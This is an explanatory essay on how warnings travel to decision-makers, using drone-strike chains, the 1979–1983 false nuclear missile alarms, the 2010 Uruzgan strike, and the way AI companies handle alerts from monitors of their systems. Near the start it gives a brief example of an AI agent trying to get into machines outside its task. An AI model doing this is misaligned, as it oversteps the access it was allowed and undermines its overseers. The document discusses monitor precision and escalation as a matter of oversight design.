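# How warnings reach human decision-makers in military operations and AI monitoring

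## How a warning reaches the person who can act on it

A warning is a message from a person or a machine that something may be wrong and that plans may need to change. In a military operation, it might be an analyst's remark that there are children near a target, or a note that a building in the target files has become a school. In a company that runs AI systems, it might be a notification that an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on computers with little supervision) is trying to get into machines outside its task. Monitors are software or sensors that watch for such problems, and a warning from a monitor is called an alert.

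Whoever notices a problem can rarely stop it. Armed forces and large companies separate the two jobs on purpose, since watching takes many people and machines, while only a few people may call off an attack or shut down a system. The decision-maker is the person with authority to stop, change or continue the activity. Most warnings must pass through several steps to reach that person, and they may get lost on the way or arrive too late to act on.

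### One warning from start to finish

In an invented example, an analyst in the United States is watching live drone video of a house in another country. An aircraft is due to strike the house in six minutes. A small figure steps out of the doorway and goes back in.

The analyst first has to notice the figure on the screen, which depends on where the camera points, how sharp the picture is and what else the analyst is doing. The analyst then has to choose how to describe it. "Child at the door", "possible child" and "one more person, small" are all fair descriptions of a few grey pixels, but they will affect a listener very differently. A hedged phrase is honest but easy to dismiss, while a firm one that turns out to be wrong makes people listen less the next time.

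The analyst also has to choose who receives the warning, though more often the equipment limits the choice to one recipient. For example, the analyst may have a chat window that the drone's crew reads but the commander doesn't. The pilot then has to relay the warning by radio to a controller, who tells the commander. Each person who passes the message on shortens it a little, because the radio is busy and there are other things to report.

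The commander hears "movement at the door". If people have been reporting movement at that door all morning, the commander learns nothing new. Even a commander who understands that a child may be inside still has to weigh the report against whatever else seems true about the house and about the danger to friendly troops. If the commander decides to hold off, the order has to go back down the same line in time to reach the person who fires.

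A warning can sometimes be acted on even after an attack has begun. Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, recounts a story from an April 1999 NATO press briefing about a pilot attacking a radar site. During the attack, the pilot noticed a church nearby and steered the weapon into the woods. Most warnings have to be relayed, but here the same person saw the problem, judged it and acted on it.

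All these steps share the same limited time. If the warning takes four of the six minutes to reach the decision-maker, two remain for thinking and for sending the decision back. Escalation, which means passing a warning to someone with more authority, brings a wider view of the situation but takes time.

An AI company goes through the same stages, but people settle some of them months in advance. An engineer writes the monitor's criteria, the alert's label and the rule for who receives it. When the monitor finds a match at three in the morning, the alert is sent in seconds, but reading it takes as long as ever. Someone who did not write the label has to work out from it what the AI system did, whether it matters and whom to wake. The Pentagon's targeting doctrine contains a similar caution. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg News report, quotes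 the statement in an appendix that automation "is not a replacement for human thinking or proactive communications."

### The people in the chain

The analyst in the example is a screener, an intelligence analyst who watches drone video from a distant site and reports what it shows. The aircrew fly the aircraft and release the weapon. A drone normally has a pilot and a sensor operator, who aims the camera, and both may be thousands of kilometres from the aircraft. The controller, or joint terminal attack controller, talks to the aircraft on behalf of the troops and clears it to fire. The ground force commander, on or near the battlefield, can order or approve the strike. Headquarters, which is above the commander and has its own intelligence staff and sometimes its own video feed, can forbid a strike or ask questions about it. Military lawyers, whom the US forces call judge advocates, advise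 on whether a target is lawful, but the commander decides. The screener tends to have the best view of the video but the least authority, and the commander may not see the video at all.

A strike on a fixed site, planned in advance, runs differently. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the missile strike that hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026, describes the US targeting cycle as six phases:

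1. the commander's objectives and guidance
2. target development and prioritization
3. analysis of which weapons would do the job
4. the commander's decision and the assignment of forces
5. mission planning and execution
6. assessment of the result

Staff check what a building is during target development. An intelligence agency supplies the classification, targeting officers at the regional command are supposed to test it against other intelligence, a judge advocate at each level reviews the target, and the commander approves it. A warning in this process may be just a corrected database entry. There are months or years in which to make the correction, but nobody feels any urgency about it until the strike list goes out, and there may be no one watching the building when the missile arrives.

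Strikes on what Quéguiner calls emerging targets fall between planned and improvised strikes. These targets appear suddenly and leave only a short time to hit them. According to a Human Rights Watch study he cites, American estimates of civilian harm in the 2003 Iraq war worked rather well for targets planned beforehand but much less well for emerging targets.

The Pentagon has also employed civilian harm mitigation teams to give early warnings. They map civilian life around possible targets and advise on reducing harm. ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (2026) reports that Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, had 16 such staff in early 2025. In a memo the reporters saw, the command's leaders argued that cutting the team would raise the risk of misidentifying targets.

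The roles in an AI company correspond only loosely to the military ones. A monitor does the screener's job of watching and sends its alert to an on-call responder, the employee on duty for urgent alerts. The alert often arrives as a page, a notification that the responder must answer at any hour. The responder makes the first decision, which is whether to dismiss the alert, investigate it, cut off the system's access, or escalate. A security team and a safety team support the responder. The security team deals with intrusions and stolen passwords, while the safety team studies harmful behaviour by the company's models and misuse by its customers. An AI agent that breaks into a server concerns both teams, so each can easily assume that the other is handling it. Leadership makes the major decisions, such as halting the training of a model or telling outsiders. If nobody answers the alert, the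 system continues or pauses according to a default chosen beforehand.

### The duty to cancel or suspend an attack

International law places a duty on the people who can stop a military attack. Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, lists precautions that attackers must take. Under Article 57(2)(a), those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. Under Article 57(2)(b), an attack already planned or under way "shall be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent" that the target is not military, that it has special protection, as a hospital does, or that the harm to civilians would be out of proportion to the expected military gain.

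The word "apparent" makes this duty depend on warnings arriving. A commander three relays away from the video learns that children are in a house only if somebody passes it on. If the message doesn't get through, the commander may have broken no rule, though somebody further down the chain may have. Quéguiner holds that responsibility exists at every link, with the intelligence service answerable for unreliable information and the planners for a negligent decision based on reliable information.

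He also reads the clause as binding everyone who takes part in an attack, especially those who carry it out, since in modern war they are often not the people who planned it. His example is an aircrew ordered to destroy a command centre who then see a protective emblem on the building. On his reading, they must suspend the attack, report what they saw and ask their superiors to confirm the target. If no confirmation comes, they must not bomb.

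In one case during NATO's campaign against Yugoslavia, the duty worked, though late. On 14 April 1999, NATO aircraft had already attacked a convoy several times when planners began to doubt that it was military, because Yugoslav forces did not usually travel in such large convoys. The planners suspended the operation for more than 20 minutes and sent a slower aircraft to look. The convoy turned out to include civilian vehicles as well as military ones, and NATO cancelled all further attacks. Quéguiner approves of the suspension but adds that the planners may still be liable for not having doubted the target before the first wave.

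There is a serious objection to letting everyone in the chain apply the clause. Suppose planners want to destroy every bridge over a river to halt an army. Each pilot, looking at one bridge, might think the harm excessive even though the operation as a whole is proportionate, and a squadron cannot break off to debate the point. Quéguiner discusses a 1982 commentary on the Protocol in which Michael Bothe and colleagues concluded that only those who gave the orders would be criminally responsible in such a case. Quéguiner answers with the example of a tank driver who sees a crowd of refugees sheltering under the bridge. The driver cannot assume that the planners knew about them, and must at least pause and ask. That seems right when the new information is about who is under the bridge, but it helps less when the doubt is about the bridge's military value, which the driver is in no position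 to judge.

The United States signed the Protocol in 1977 but never ratified it, so the treaty does not bind the country. US officials have still accepted much of Article 57, and *Unofficial United States Guide to the First Additional Protocol* (Richard, 2019) collects their statements. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, found the article militarily acceptable except for the clause on cancelling attacks, which they wanted to apply only to commanders with authority to end an attack. They worried about discipline, because a soldier who refused to fight could plead at a court-martial that the civilian harm had looked excessive, and prosecutors might have to reveal secret information to prove otherwise.

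This disagreement matters for warnings because, if the clause binds the aircrew, the person who sees the child already has a duty to stop. If it binds only commanders with authority to end the attack, stopping it depends almost entirely on the relays that carry the warning to them.

Later American texts require an attack to be called off in one situation and permit it in another. Under the 2013 edition of the joint targeting doctrine, as Richard quotes it, an attack "must be cancelled or suspended" once it becomes apparent that the target is no longer a lawful military objective. Under the 2016 edition of the Law of War Manual, the Defense Department's legal guidance for its personnel, commanders "may decide" to cancel or suspend an attack on a military target, or may authorize subordinates to do so, if they receive new information about expected civilian casualties. The Manual separately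 forbids attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm. It also leaves subordinate commanders free to call off an attack in light of new information unless they have orders to the contrary.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the "must" still stands, because the Pentagon revised the targeting doctrine in April 2026 without releasing it. According to NDTV, the newest public edition dates from 2018. Lawyers also disagree, or at least differ in how carefully they speak, about how much of Article 57 binds the United States as customary law, which arises from the settled practice of states and needs no treaty. Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, names Articles 57(1) and 57(2)(a), the duties of constant care and verification, as customary law but does not make that claim for the clause on cancelling. Just Security describes Article 57 as binding custom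 without making this distinction, though the duties it then discusses are also care and verification. The U.S. Army's *Basics of Law of Armed Conflict* (2019) cautions that partner states are often bound by the Protocol, so in a joint operation the same warning could reach two officers with different legal obligations.

### Misses, false alarms and rare events

A monitor can miss an event it should flag, or raise a false alarm by flagging one it shouldn't. Loosening the criteria for flagging events usually leads to fewer misses and more false alarms. How much trouble the false alarms cause depends on the base rate, which is the share of all monitored events that should be flagged.

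Call the base rate *b*, the share of real events that the monitor detects *s*, and the share of harmless events that set it off *f*. Then real events that produce an alert make up *sb* of everything watched, and harmless events that produce one make up *f*(1 − *b*). Precision, the share of alerts that are true, is

precision = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

If one event in 10,000 is real, a monitor that catches 95% of real events (*s* = 0.95) and reacts wrongly to only 1% of harmless ones (*f* = 0.01) will still produce mostly false alerts. Out of a million events, 100 are real, and the monitor catches 95 of them. It also reacts to 1% of the 999,900 harmless events, which adds 9,999 false alerts. Fewer than 1% of the 10,094 alerts are real, so a responder who dismissed all of them unread would be right more than 99% of the time.

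Better detection hardly improves precision. Even a monitor that caught all 100 real events would have a precision just under 1%. Cutting the false-alarm rate a hundredfold, to 1 in 10,000, would raise precision to about 49%. Using the original monitor only on activity where one event in 100 is real would have the same effect.

An alert with low precision can still be useful. In the example, it raises the chance that something is wrong from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 106, which easily justifies a quick second look but not shutting down a company's systems. How many second looks a team can manage depends on its staffing and where it sets its thresholds.

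The same arithmetic can show that most warnings from a human screener are true, because civilians are not rare in villages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that civilians are present at 30% of the houses under watch, and that a screener reports them at 70% of the houses where they are present and 10% of the houses where they are not. Three out of four of the screener's reports are then true. A commander who has learned to assume that automatic alarms are false would be badly wrong to assume the same of this screener's reports.

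The base rate of outdated entries in target databases is much harder to guess, because an organisation would presumably have corrected any it knew about. NDTV reports that several targeting experts hope to see automated checks of targets against public sources such as Google Maps, which would flag anomalies for human review. The precision of those flags would depend on the base rate.

### What relays do to a message

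Suppose a warning passes through five handovers, each of which preserves it 90% of the time. If the failures are independent, the warning survives all five about 59% of the time (0.9⁵), even though every person in the chain does well. For it to arrive 90% of the time, each handover would have to succeed about 98% of the time.

Multiplying the success rates is only valid if a failure at one handover doesn't affect the chance of failure at the next, which is often untrue in practice. One radio fault can cut off several relays at once. People in the same operation tend to share a belief about the target, so a report that seems implausible to one of them seems implausible to all. A relay who softens "child" to "person" also makes the next one more likely to leave that detail out. With the same 90% success rate at each handover, the overall delivery rate could be as high as 90% if all the failures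 happen on the same occasions, or as low as 50% if no two ever do.

Backup routes are especially vulnerable to shared causes of failure. Two chains that each deliver a warning 59% of the time will get it through by at least one route 83% of the time if they are independent. The second chain adds nothing if the same fault blocks both. Reviewers who work from one file can all miss the same error. Just Security observes that in the Minab strike, a lawyer's review that started from the school's outdated classification would not have revealed the error. A check against recent satellite imagery, which showed the building's civilian use, would not have depended on that classification.

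## False missile warnings in the United States and the Soviet Union, 1979–1983

A land-based Soviet missile would have taken about half an hour to reach the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the coast would have taken much less. The American warning system therefore had to carry an alert from a sensor to the president within minutes, while giving people along the way a chance to stop a false one. It gave several false warnings of attack in 1979 and 1980, and a Soviet system did the same in 1983.

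### The ladder of telephone conferences

Satellites detected the heat of a burning rocket motor, and ground radars then tracked the missile. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, the report of a two-senator inquiry, Hart and Goldwater (1980) call this pairing a fundamental feature of the design. A cloud or a forest fire may resemble a rocket on a heat sensor, but is unlikely to resemble one on radar too.

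Four command posts received the results. Two were NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, and Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, which ran the nuclear bombers. The other two were the Pentagon's command centre and its backup in Maryland. The satellites and the newest coastal radars sent data straight to all four. The other radars sent data only to NORAD, which analysed it and sent the results to the other three posts.

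When something looked like a launch, the posts talked by telephone at one of three levels:

- **Missile display conference.** Duty officers at the four posts compared what they saw, until NORAD's commander judged whether there was a threat.
- **Threat assessment conference.** If a threat seemed possible, more senior people joined, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They could order early steps to keep aircraft from being caught on the ground.
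- **Missile attack conference.** If the threat persisted, all the senior leaders joined, including the president.

If NORAD rated its confidence in an attack medium or high, a threat assessment conference, the middle level, immediately became a missile attack conference, the top level. This rule appears in a White House table from February 1977, published by the National Security Archive, a research institute that collects declassified records. The White House's communications duty officer joined the call at the middle level, but the president did not.

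Hart and Goldwater counted how often the posts used each level:

| Type of conference | 1979 | January–June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

Duty officers thus dealt with a possible threat about eight times a month, and almost always resolved it among themselves. None of the four threat assessments involved a real attack, as expected when real attacks are so rare. Two resulted from the computer faults described below, and the other two from real objects that the sensors had detected.

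On 3 October 1979, a radar on the West Coast reported with high confidence that a submarine had launched a missile that would land off Oregon. Colonel William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, joined the call about it at four in the morning. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), Odom told Brzezinski that the duty officer should technically have opened another kind of call, which would have included Brzezinski and the defence secretary. The officers had considered doing so. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) quotes Odom wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes". Two days later, in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* (1979), he reported that the cause was still unknown and that a falling space object now seemed a less probable explanation. Hart and Goldwater later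 attributed the alarm to such an object, a rocket body near the end of its orbit.

The other alarm, in March 1980, began with real Soviet missiles launched from the Kuril Islands. Such launches were not unusual, but the area one missile might reach included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Strategic Air Command changed its readiness two minutes before the threat assessment conference began. According to Odom's *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980), the conference ended after five minutes, once the posts had worked out that the missiles would land in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East.

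That haste came partly from strategy, because American planners had an option to launch missiles on warning, before Soviet warheads landed. National Security Archive (2019) documents criticism from inside the government that this option could lead to accidental launches. A president who waits for explosions will find out that a warning was false when none come, but launching on warning removes this last check.

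### Test data on live screens, November 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD showed a mass Soviet attack. Test software simulating an attack had got into the live display, and NORAD's computers automatically passed the simulated data to other command posts. Defence Secretary Harold Brown described the next few minutes in a memo to President Carter, preserved with Odom's (1979) covering note in *NORAD False Alarm*.

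NORAD's operators could not tell at first that the attack was simulated, so they began the procedures for a real one, and an officer at the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference. Within 60 seconds, staff at the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command had noticed that their direct sensor feeds did not match the display. NORAD's staff began to see the same inconsistencies after about a minute. Their screen showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on the way, but the radars were working normally and had detected none, and the satellites had not detected any launches. The conference ruled the warning false less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes from the appearance of the test data to NORAD's assessment that no attack was under way.

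By then ten fighters had taken off, and so had the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war, though the president was not on board, according to the National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012). Accounts differ on whether the nuclear forces went on higher alert. In a memo the same month, Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that nobody had ordered a higher alert for any nuclear force. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, writes that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. Brown was writing close to the event, but he also wanted to reassure the president.

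The most famous story about this alarm comes from the memoir of Robert Gates, later defence secretary, who heard it from Brzezinski. In Gates's account, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski believed that the president would have only three to seven minutes to order retaliation. He was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. Gates may have the wrong date, because according to official records, the mass-attack alarm that came in the early hours was the one in June 1980.

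Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* repeats the claim. But after four months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that his staff could not reproduce the failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD officers told Hart that they had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing, but their superiors had refused for lack of funds.

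### A faulty chip, June 1980

NORAD sent the other command posts a continuous stream of messages to show that the lines were working. Each message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In the spring of 1980, a chip in the equipment that assembled these messages began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route and showed no missiles, and nobody there could see what the other posts were receiving.

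There was a brief hint of the fault on 28 May. According to Brown's next memo to Carter, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and the backup centre's showed 9,000 for a similarly short time. Technicians began to investigate. The fault returned on 3 June, at about 2:26 in the morning in Washington, and lasted longer. This timeline combines Brown's memo with Hart and Goldwater's report:

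| Time after first false display | Events |
|---|---|
| 0 | Strategic Air Command's display shows two submarine-launched missiles, then more 18 seconds later. The count soon reaches 200. NORAD, asked by telephone, sees none. |
| Under 2 minutes | Strategic Air Command sends bomber crews to their aircraft to start engines. The display clears a little later, and the crews shut the engines down but stay aboard. |
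| 6 minutes | The same display shows 2,020 missiles. |
| 12 minutes | The Pentagon's display begins to show 200 missiles. Its duty officer opens a missile display conference. |
| Shortly afterwards | The Pentagon's display shows 220 land-based missiles, all of which have supposedly landed already. The duty officer raises the call to a threat assessment conference. |
| 32 minutes | The threat assessment conference ends. |
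| 33 minutes | Strategic Air Command ends its alert. |

Officers told the Senate inquiry that every post had judged the data wrong within minutes because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and the posts were seeing different numbers.

Even so, the call went up a level. In Brown's account, this happened after 220 missiles appeared on the Pentagon's display. Hart and Goldwater write that the duty officer did it to end the incident by making sure everyone knew there was no threat. Pacific Command's airborne command post prepared for take-off whenever such a conference began. It took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no attack and, according to the National Security Archive, stayed up for several hours. At Andrews Air Force Base near Washington, the president's command plane taxied into position, but a senior watch officer told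 the crew to hold there, according to an official summary in the National Security Archive.

Engineers installed a program to catch the fault, but it failed when false missiles appeared again on the afternoon of 6 June. Bomber crews started their engines a second time. The command posts opened a missile display conference after two minutes, NORAD immediately said that it had no confidence in the displays, and the alert ended after 17 minutes. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) notes that this time the alarm did not lead to a threat assessment conference. Hart and Goldwater explain that NORAD had been running its equipment in the same configuration as on 3 June to make the fault recur. The equipment was still connected to the other command posts at the time.

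### What the engineers and auditors changed

NORAD rewrote the line-checking messages so that they no longer looked like attack warnings with the numbers set to zero. It also added error checks and gave its staff a display of what they were sending to the other posts. The posts kept a voice line open to identify false displays quickly. A separate test facility, of the kind NORAD had wanted before the November alarm, began operating in September 1980.

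Strategic Air Command also changed the orders for its duty officer, who had been required to alert the bomber force on any sign of attack. In most conditions, the officer now had to compare NORAD's data with the direct feeds from the sensors first.

The investigators disagreed about what caused the faults. Hart and Goldwater criticised the slow federal rules for buying computers and wanted the warning system exempted from them. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found in its 1981 report *NORAD's Missile Warning System* that the law on computer purchases had nothing to do with the problems. It blamed poor planning and management, and noted that the Air Force had accepted a deficient computer system in September 1979, two months before the test data reached the live screens.

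The chip had cost 46 cents, but the GAO testified in 1985 that fixing it and the testing problems had cost more than $16 million. It also testified that false reports were still occurring and that NORAD's computers and those of other commands did not process data identically.

### Petrov's decision, September 1983

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a bunker south of Moscow on the night of 26 September 1983. The bunker received data from a new group of Soviet satellites that monitored American missile fields for launches. Relations with Washington were bad, and less than four weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner. Shortly after midnight the system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov telephoned his superiors and told them it was a false alarm. The Soviets attributed the error to sunlight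 reflecting off high clouds.

In later interviews, Petrov gave several reasons for his decision. He expected a real American first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, so five made little sense. He knew the satellite system was new and did not fully trust it. Ground radars had also not confirmed the launches. This was weak evidence in the first minutes, because radar cannot detect a missile until it rises above the horizon. He told the BBC in 2013 that he had never been sure the alarm was false and had put the odds at about even.

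His argument about numbers led him to the right conclusion because this fault happened to show only five missiles. The American displays of June 1980 had shown 200 and then 2,020, and an officer who relied only on the size of the attack would have found those warnings more convincing.

The evidence for the alarm includes more than Petrov's own account. General Yury Votintsev, who had commanded the Soviet missile defence forces, disclosed it in the 1990s and confirmed that Petrov had acted correctly. Most of what is known about what Petrov saw, thought and felt in the bunker comes from interviews he gave many years later. Petrov said that he did not fill in the log during the alarm and that his superiors reprimanded him for it.

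It is hard to establish whether Petrov's decision prevented a war, because he could not launch missiles himself and nobody can know how his superiors would have responded to a report of an attack. They would still have had to decide whether to believe it, and the radars would have had several more minutes to show that no missiles were coming.

### Safeguards or luck

After the November alarm, Brown told Carter that "the systems worked as designed". Hart and Goldwater reached a similar conclusion about the June 1980 alarms, writing that people had caught the machines' errors. The strongest evidence for this view is the direct line from sensors to command posts. The simulated attack and the faulty chip both corrupted what NORAD sent out, but neither affected the satellites and radars, so officers could check the alerts against uncorrupted sensor data.

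The GAO told Congress in 1985 that forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". According to the National Security Archive's summary, the political scientist Scott Sagan thinks officials learned too little because they blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape instead of the organisation. He also points out that the alarms could have turned out worse if Soviet missile tests had been under way or relations with Moscow had been more tense.

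By a rough calculation, the first of these coincidences was unlikely on an ordinary day. There were 147 conferences about possible threats in the 18 months to June 1980. Assuming each concerned ten minutes of suspicious activity, a computer fault at a random moment would have had about a 1 in 500 chance of overlapping with such activity. But faults and launches may not be independent. In a crisis, both sides might hold more exercises and strain their equipment more, just when officers were readier to believe in an attack. The alarms of 1979 and 1980 did not test the system under those conditions.

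Some of the clues that exposed the false alarms were also lucky. The faulty chip produced random numbers that differed between command posts, which made the June alarms easier to doubt. The November test data depicted a plausible attack, so the officers had to rely much more on the sensors. The record gives good reason to trust the sensor check, but less reason to think people would have spotted a convincing false attack without it.

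These cases also give little evidence of how the same people would treat a true warning, because a duty officer who dismissed every alert would have been right in all of them. In June 1980, Brown told Carter that he was determined that repeated false alarms should not "cause a real alarm to be ignored". Hart and Goldwater asked whether the controllers could have handled a real attack if stray data had come before it, since there had been some confusion even after everyone agreed that the data were wrong. The March 1980 launches are slightly reassuring, because officers did escalate when real missiles appeared to threaten North America.

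The United States dealt with uncertain warnings by separating easily reversed precautions from irreversible ones. Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, explained that bombers had to go to a higher state of readiness on any missile warning, however unlikely, because they needed time to escape. Crews could start their engines while officers were still checking the alert, and shut them down if it proved false. But the other side can see such precautions as a warning of attack. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev protested to Carter about the November alarm, and when reporters asked in 1980 whether an American alert could set off a Soviet one, a US defence official would not rule it out.

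Later American rules make the same trade-off between speed and false reports differently for different missiles. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”*, examines a 2011 instruction that the military released in redacted form in 2018 and may since have replaced. The instruction still relies on both heat sensors and radar for attacks on North America, but for shorter-range missiles aimed at troops abroad, it accepts more false reports in exchange for speed. In peacetime, an operator sending one of these regional warnings must take two separate actions, such as pressing the release button twice. In a crisis or war, the site commander may reduce that to one.

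## Uruzgan, 2010: how reports of children were weakened on the way to the commander

On 21 February 2010, an American captain ordered an attack on three vehicles in southern Afghanistan. He never saw the vehicles, and most of what he knew about them came from a drone crew in Nevada, through the controller beside him. Unlike the officers who judged the missile alarms of 1979 and 1980, he could not check doubtful information against the sensors.

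The two SUVs and the pickup carried more than 30 civilians. Most were Hazaras, a group the Taliban had long persecuted, and they were travelling together for safety. Analysts in Florida reported children at the vehicles more than three hours before the attack.

An unusual amount of evidence survives. The file from the US military's investigation, led by Major General Timothy McHale, runs to about 2,000 pages. *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (Cloud, Moore and Welsh, 2011) contains the official record of the radio calls and cockpit talk. *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, a Geographical Imaginations essay that reconstructs the night from McHale's file, adds the analysts' text messages. All times below are local.

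### Who could see and hear what

A US special forces team landed near the village of Khod at 0300 with 30 Afghan soldiers and police, looking for a Taliban explosives factory. They overheard radio calls for Taliban fighters to gather. An AC-130 gunship then spotted vehicles a few miles to the north. At 0455, with no evidence of who was inside, the team's controller radioed that "those vehicles are bad" and that he would have to work on getting enough to justify engaging them. A Predator drone began following the vehicles soon after 0500, and the gunship, short of fuel, left at 0534.

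| Place | People | Saw the video? | Saw the screeners' messages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurlburt Field, Florida | Screeners | Yes | Wrote them |
| Creech Air Force Base, Nevada | Drone pilot, sensor operator, mission intelligence coordinator | Yes | Yes |
| Khod | Controller, ground force commander | No | No |
| Kandahar | Special forces command post | Yes | Yes |
| In the air, later in the morning | Crews of two attack helicopters | No | No |

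The screeners typed their findings into a chat window. The coordinator in Nevada read them aloud, and the pilot decided what to radio to the controller, who told the commander in person. The lead screener was a civilian contractor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Civilian contractors playing key roles in U.S. drone operations* (2011). She had no direct line to the controller, and her team could not tell what the pilot was passing on. The controller could not see the chat. The commander had to decide whether to attack without the pictures or the screeners' messages, which the drone crew and the Kandahar post both had.

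### From "two children" to "only one adolescent"

At 0534 the screeners reported a "possible weapon" on a man in the back of the pickup, and the pilot radioed it to the controller as a possible rifle. At 0536 the screeners reported "at least one child" near an SUV. At 0537 they added that the child was helping the men load the SUV.

The crew didn't believe the analyst's report of a child. The sensor operator swore, asked where, and said he doubted that "they have kids out at this hour". The pilot asked why the analyst hadn't written "possible child", and why the screeners were so quick to report children but not a rifle.

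At 0538 the screeners wrote that two children were at the red SUV. The coordinator read this out and added that he had not seen them. The pilot then told the controller that the screeners' unit was calling a "possible rifle in the Hilux and two possible children in the SUV". The screeners had used the word "possible" for the rifle, but the pilot added it to their report of the children.

He later told McHale that this was how his crew normally spoke. If a screener reported something and the crew weren't sure of it, the crew would tell the controller they had a "possible". This habit is reasonable up to a point, since a crew shouldn't vouch for something only an analyst has seen. A non-commissioned officer at the Bagram headquarters also maintained that every call before the attack had been a "possible". But when he read the chat messages into the record for McHale, none of those about children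 included the word, though he may not have read them verbatim.

The pilot presented the crew's doubt about the children as the screeners', which weakens the defence. The controller could not know that the screeners had hedged about the rifle but not about the children. Holder (2021) points out in *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians* that the crew had no authority to alter the screeners' calls. The pilot could have said "Screeners report two children, we haven't seen them", which would have taken no longer and kept both opinions.

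At 0540 the screeners wrote that a man had helped a child into the back of the SUV. The crew, watching the pickup, thought they saw a scuffle. At 0541 the pilot radioed a report of the "potential use of human shields" without consulting the screeners. The drone squadron's commander later argued that such a report would make everyone more cautious about shooting. The pilot's report also implied that the other people in the vehicles were Taliban.

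The crew's disbelief in the reports of children wavered. In transcript excerpts that Swanson reproduces on the anti-war site World Beyond War, the pilot says at 0551 that the reports of children and shields are "both pretty accurate now". At 0737 the sensor operator says he saw one figure "short enough to be a child".

A minute later, the pilot gave the controller a count of 21 military-age males, no women and two possible children. The controller asked whether "children" meant "teenagers or toddlers", a choice that did not clearly cover a child of seven or ten. The sensor operator suggested about twelve, again without asking the screeners, and the pilot radioed that these were "potential adolescents", probably in their early teens. The screeners agreed, then revised their count, and the pilot passed on "only one adolescent". The controller promised to tell the commander and added that "12-13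 years old with a weapon is just as dangerous", although the pilot's message had not mentioned a weapon.

So the screeners contributed to the last change. They may have had a better view by then, or the crew's suggestion may have swayed them. The child whom a man had helped into a car at 0540 was now described as old enough to fight.

### How the crew treated reports of weapons

At 0529 the crew had been unable to see any weapons, and the pilot explained that Afghan men hid them by wrapping them in their clothes. He therefore treated the lack of visible rifles as a sign of concealment, but the presence of children was doubted when none could be seen.

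At about 0624, the screeners reported a man who appeared to be holding a weapon, and the pilot relayed their wording without adding any doubt. Two minutes later the coordinator mentioned another weapon, on the ground. The sensor operator had demanded a still image after the first report of a child, but responded to this report by saying, "I didn't quite catch that but I believe it."

Hedges about the threat also disappeared elsewhere in the chain. At 0536 the Kandahar log recorded a report from the commander that the drone had positively identified 43 to 55 people "in two groups carrying weapons". The pilot had just radioed one possible rifle. At about 0545 the controller told the crew that the commander had asked for an "AirTIC", special forces slang for aircraft called in as a precaution. The request reached the helicopter crews as a "TIC", which means troops in contact with the enemy,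 so they scrambled believing their colleagues were already in trouble. One of the helicopter crew radioed that the trucks had "heavy weapons", which the drone crew had never identified.

The screeners made mistakes. They and the crew reported three rifles between them, but searches after the attack found no weapons. The lead screener found the passengers' dawn prayer suspicious because her training had taught her that fighters pray before an attack. Even so, the screeners supplied the most important reassuring evidence of the morning, and the commander never heard it.

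### The vehicles turn away

Shortly before 0655 two F-15 jets flew over the vehicles. The commander, who had asked for helicopters, was furious because he thought the jets' noise would warn the occupants. The vehicles, which had been heading south towards Khod, turned west. At 0708 the controller suggested to the pilot that they were either trying to flank his team or avoiding contact, and the pilot answered that he couldn't tell yet.

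From about 0710 the lead screener followed the route on a digital map with a colleague and saw that the vehicles had passed every road they might have used to circle back. She wrote that they seemed to be "evading the area". The coordinator replied that it was too soon to tell. She wrote again that the vehicles were "too far away from blue [friendly] forces to be flanking", and he answered that the jets had spooked them.

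The pilot did not pass on either message. He told McHale's team that treating the movement as possible flanking was "the most conservative call" because it protected the soldiers on the ground. His caution covered only the risk of leaving Americans exposed. One of the investigators, a former brigade commander, said that to him "conservative" meant not firing.

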